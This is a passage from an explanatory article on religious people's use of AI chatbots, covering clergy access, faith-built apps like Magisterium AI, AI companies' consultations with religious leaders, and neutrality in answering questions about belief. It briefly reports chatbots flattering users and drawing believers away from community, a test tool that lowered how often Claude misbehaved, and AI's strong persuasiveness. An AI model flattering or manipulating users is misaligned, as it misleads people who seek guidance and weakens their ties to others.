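Palka suggests that what people do with the answer is a more useful test. A member of his church often brings him something AI has written and asks, "What do you think?" Palka finds ChatGPT most useful when it sends people back to a pastor, a small group or a friend with a better question, and he sees a risk when it draws someone into isolation. His church meets in about 30 homes during the week, so its members have people to go back to, but the test is harder to pass for someone who has nobody to ask.

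### What about people who have nobody else to ask?

Some Christians defend chatbots by saying they reach people whom clergy don't. Relevant Magazine's *The Rise of Christian Chatbots Sparks Debate Among Faith Leaders* notes that the apps can give a prayer to someone who doesn't know what to say, and that a person who rarely attends church may see one as a safe way back. Churches in Western countries have also long been short of clergy.

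*Digital Chaplains and the Danger of Substitute Shepherds* is critical of AI chaplains, but it warns church leaders against simply forbidding them without understanding the need that leads people to use them. One attraction it lists is that people can ask a machine questions without risking embarrassment. A congregation that learned this about its members could change how it receives their questions. The article also says leaders can expect to discover sin that is pulling people away from the community, so it doesn't attribute all chatbot use to failures of the church.

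The argument about access may not describe most users. Nica, a Christian who told AFP that she uses AI as "an added layer", has a church community and spiritual mentors. She asks a chatbot because she sometimes has "random thoughts about the Bible" and wants an answer at once. Her case fits evidence from Boston College that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often than others do. The NPR/Ipsos figures don't show how many of the roughly 68 people who sought guidance had anyone else to ask.

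A woman leaving St. Patrick's Cathedral in New York told AFP that people who want to believe in God should talk to people who believe. Waleed Kadous, who developed the Muslim chatbot Ansari, worries that believers may drift toward more individual practice because models often flatter users and focus on them instead of their community. A chatbot could then make it easier for believers to stay away from that community.

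Companies also have a commercial incentive to keep people using their chatbots. Christianity Today (2026) reports that users of the church technology company Gloo's chatbot are "getting more personal" with it "than with most pastors". That might alarm a pastor, but it benefits a company that sells chatbots. A subscription app also gains little when a user finds a congregation and stops needing the app.

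Harry Plantinga, a professor at Calvin University in Michigan, is trying a design that avoids this problem. Broadview's *‘Remember, it lies to you’* (2026) describes his app, Journee, a chatbot that acts as a spiritual director as part of a study group on centering prayer, a form of silent Christian meditation. Its users therefore already have other people to talk to. This makes the app safer, but also means it doesn't reach the isolated people at the center of the access argument.

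AI could also give people more time with clergy. Christopher Benek, a pastor in Miami, says AI now speeds up administration and research that used to take him hours, leaving him more time for face-to-face ministry. If other pastors also spend the time they save seeing people in person, AI could indirectly help those who are isolated.

### Should religious communities build the systems themselves?

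If people are going to ask chatbots about God anyway, religious communities may want a say in the answers. They can build their own chatbots or try to influence general-purpose ones.

Longbeard, a Catholic company in Rome, has taken the first route. Its robots scan old books and manuscripts, and its chatbot, Magisterium AI, draws on a library of church documents. The library held 27,000 documents when Brasch described it in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful* for The Washington Post. As with other faith apps, the library doesn't control everything the model writes. Longbeard has also made Ephrem, a small model that its chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, calls "a little angel on your shoulder". Ephrem uses the lives of saints to plan a user's life.

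Governments are also involved. Qatar is backing Fanar, a family of Arabic-first models designed to reflect Islamic values. Since 2023, Taiwan has held assemblies in which citizens discuss how AI should behave. Developers have used the conclusions to shape local models, including some that reflect communities' spiritual beliefs.

A religious community's own chatbot mainly affects people who choose to use it, but it could also be used to seek converts. The Economist mentions a forthcoming study, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, in which AI was "reliably more persuasive" than experienced speakers, including debating champions. Religious leaders who worry that secular chatbots will weaken their members' faith should expect other religions to have the same worry about the chatbots those leaders build.

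Influencing a general chatbot affects many more people, including people of other faiths or no faith. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies". By 2026, AI companies were asking religious leaders for help. According to The Washington Post's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, Anthropic held a two-day summit with about 15 Christian leaders, where topics included how its chatbot Claude should respond to grieving users and whether Claude could be a "child of God".

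In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI also attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, along with Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helped set it up, hopes for a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. Scientific American describes a late April meeting between Anthropic and a very similar list of religions. This may well be the same event, so counting the two reports separately could overstate how much consultation has taken place.

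The most concrete result so far has little to do with religion. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a discussion with scholars about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before important actions, and it misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision process. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The tool may make Claude a safer agent, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude gives better advice to people who are grieving.

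Critics have called the meetings "ethics washing", meaning that a company uses religion's moral seriousness to improve its reputation. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, thinks Anthropic is sincere, and says that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it weren't. He also recalls that some sessions were awkward and that participants wondered what would happen with their comments.

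Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions and what their business model rewards rather than by their intentions. This is the better approach, and it is practical here because the consortium CEFE-AI has already measured how often Claude and other models bring up religion. If the consultations affect the spiritual guidance that models give, repeating such tests on later models should show a change, though a change alone wouldn't prove that the consultations caused it.

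Others object to the whole exercise. Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that it is at best a distraction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks that asking how to make these systems good skips the question of whether to build them. Shields argues for agreed norms on the grounds that regulation can't keep up with AI. Croft also wants faith communities to take part in the debate, but in his farewell speech to the House of Lords he called on governments to keep control. His concerns included misinformation and the concentration of power, according to Christian Today's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop*.

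### Who can speak for a religion?

A company that wants to consult a religion has to decide whom to invite, which is easier for some religions than for others.

| Religion or church | Who has spoken | Authority over other believers |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | Pope Leo XIV, in an encyclical | Official teaching for the whole church |
| Latter-day Saints | The church, in its handbook | Applies to every congregation |
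| Southern Baptists | The Convention, in a resolution | An opinion; each church governs itself |
| Church of England | Steven Croft | One bishop's view, not church policy |
| Buddhism | The Dalai Lama, Juewei Shi | Influential, but nobody speaks for all Buddhists |
| Judaism | Individual rabbis | No central authority |
| Islam | Individual scholars and developers | No central authority for Sunnis; many Shia follow a senior cleric |
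| Hinduism | The Hindu Temple Society of North America, at the roundtable | No central authority |

Consultation therefore tends to favor religions with a central authority. The Vatican has held talks with Silicon Valley, known as the Minerva Dialogues, for almost a decade, and they have included Google executives, according to the US bishops' conference article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). No Hindu or Sunni leader could hold such talks on behalf of all Hindus or all Sunnis. Representatives who attend may also want different things. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in the roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently".

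Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, asks whether a language model can truly communicate Islamic meaning if it mixes together whatever was in its training text. Muslims need to know whether an act is required, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden, and whose judgment that is. In 1999, for example, the European Council for Fatwa and Research allowed Muslims in Europe to buy a home with an interest-bearing mortgage under certain conditions, but many other scholars disagreed. A chatbot that answers "Islam forbids it" gives one side of that dispute without telling the user that scholars disagree.

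Bible chatbots do something similar. A study described in Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* found that they favor evangelical interpretations and say little about symbolic readings or those based on church tradition. Jonas Kurlberg, one of the researchers, thinks this matters because people often assume that AI is neutral and so are less likely to question it. An Orthodox Christian could absorb evangelical theology from a chatbot this way.

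### What do the companies promise?

In the October 2026 report that counted ChatGPT's religious requests, OpenAI wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth or a replacement for spiritual guidance". According to The Christian Post, the company added that these roles belong to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations".

The same report counted about 16 million requests a week about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. That is consistent with OpenAI's statement if the people who sent them also turn to clergy, but the count doesn't measure whether they do. To act on that statement, OpenAI could measure how often ChatGPT suggests talking to clergy or a congregation when that would help. CEFE-AI's tests suggest that chatbots rarely do so unless the user mentions religion first.

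OpenAI's statement is also more specific about religion than the Model Spec, which contains the rules that shape ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Kadous says that the Model Spec and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, mostly "omit religion", and Wingate and colleagues found the same. General rules still apply to religious questions. An earlier version of the Model Spec, summarized by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included instructions to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from across a range of opinion and avoid sycophancy.

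Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", which it describes as a principle in Claude's constitution. A chatbot would fall short of this principle if a user asked about both therapy and prayer and it gave three paragraphs on therapy but one line on prayer. The principle doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when the user mentions neither.

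The two companies also describe a chatbot's influence differently. The December 2025 Model Spec, as quoted by CEFE-AI, gives an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's research on religious and other wisdom traditions, expects a model's "moral formation" to have "a huge impact" on its users, and compares this to the influence of Harry Potter characters on readers. Lubinski's view is closer to Pope Leo's, and it is more realistic, because when so many people ask the same chatbot about guilt or death, its tendencies will influence some of them, even if its developers only meant it to assist.

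### Is there such a thing as a neutral answer?

If someone asks whether the angel Gabriel spoke to Muhammad, a chatbot could answer yes, as an imam would, or say there is no good evidence for angels. Under rules like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it will probably reply that Muslims believe Gabriel spoke to him.

That reply is fair in the sense that the chatbot can use the same wording for the resurrection of Jesus or the enlightenment of the Buddha. It suits a student writing an essay. But it describes Islam from the outside, as a set of opinions that some people hold. A Muslim who wants help with prayer may find that distance strange, just as the student would find an answer from inside the religion strange.

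OpenAI's disclaimer lists "individuals" first among those who decide religious truth, which reflects a view that many Protestants and secular people share. A Catholic could read this as taking sides, because Catholic teaching gives the authority to interpret revelation to the pope and the bishops.

Michael Graham of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organization, wants the industry to develop a "principled pluralist framework". Ostling's *Chatbots And The Soul* describes this as a nonsectarian framework that would still depict each religion fully, accurately and fairly. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, wants people to be able to customize the models they use, which Tang thinks would prevent a "flattening" of beliefs. The two proposals complement each other, because people who never customize a model still need a fair default.

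Customization has a drawback for people with doubts. A teenager whose parents set the family chatbot to answer as a strict believer would get little help thinking about leaving the religion, and might not know the setting existed. Any chatbot that answers from within a religious tradition should therefore tell users whose view it is giving and how to ask for another.
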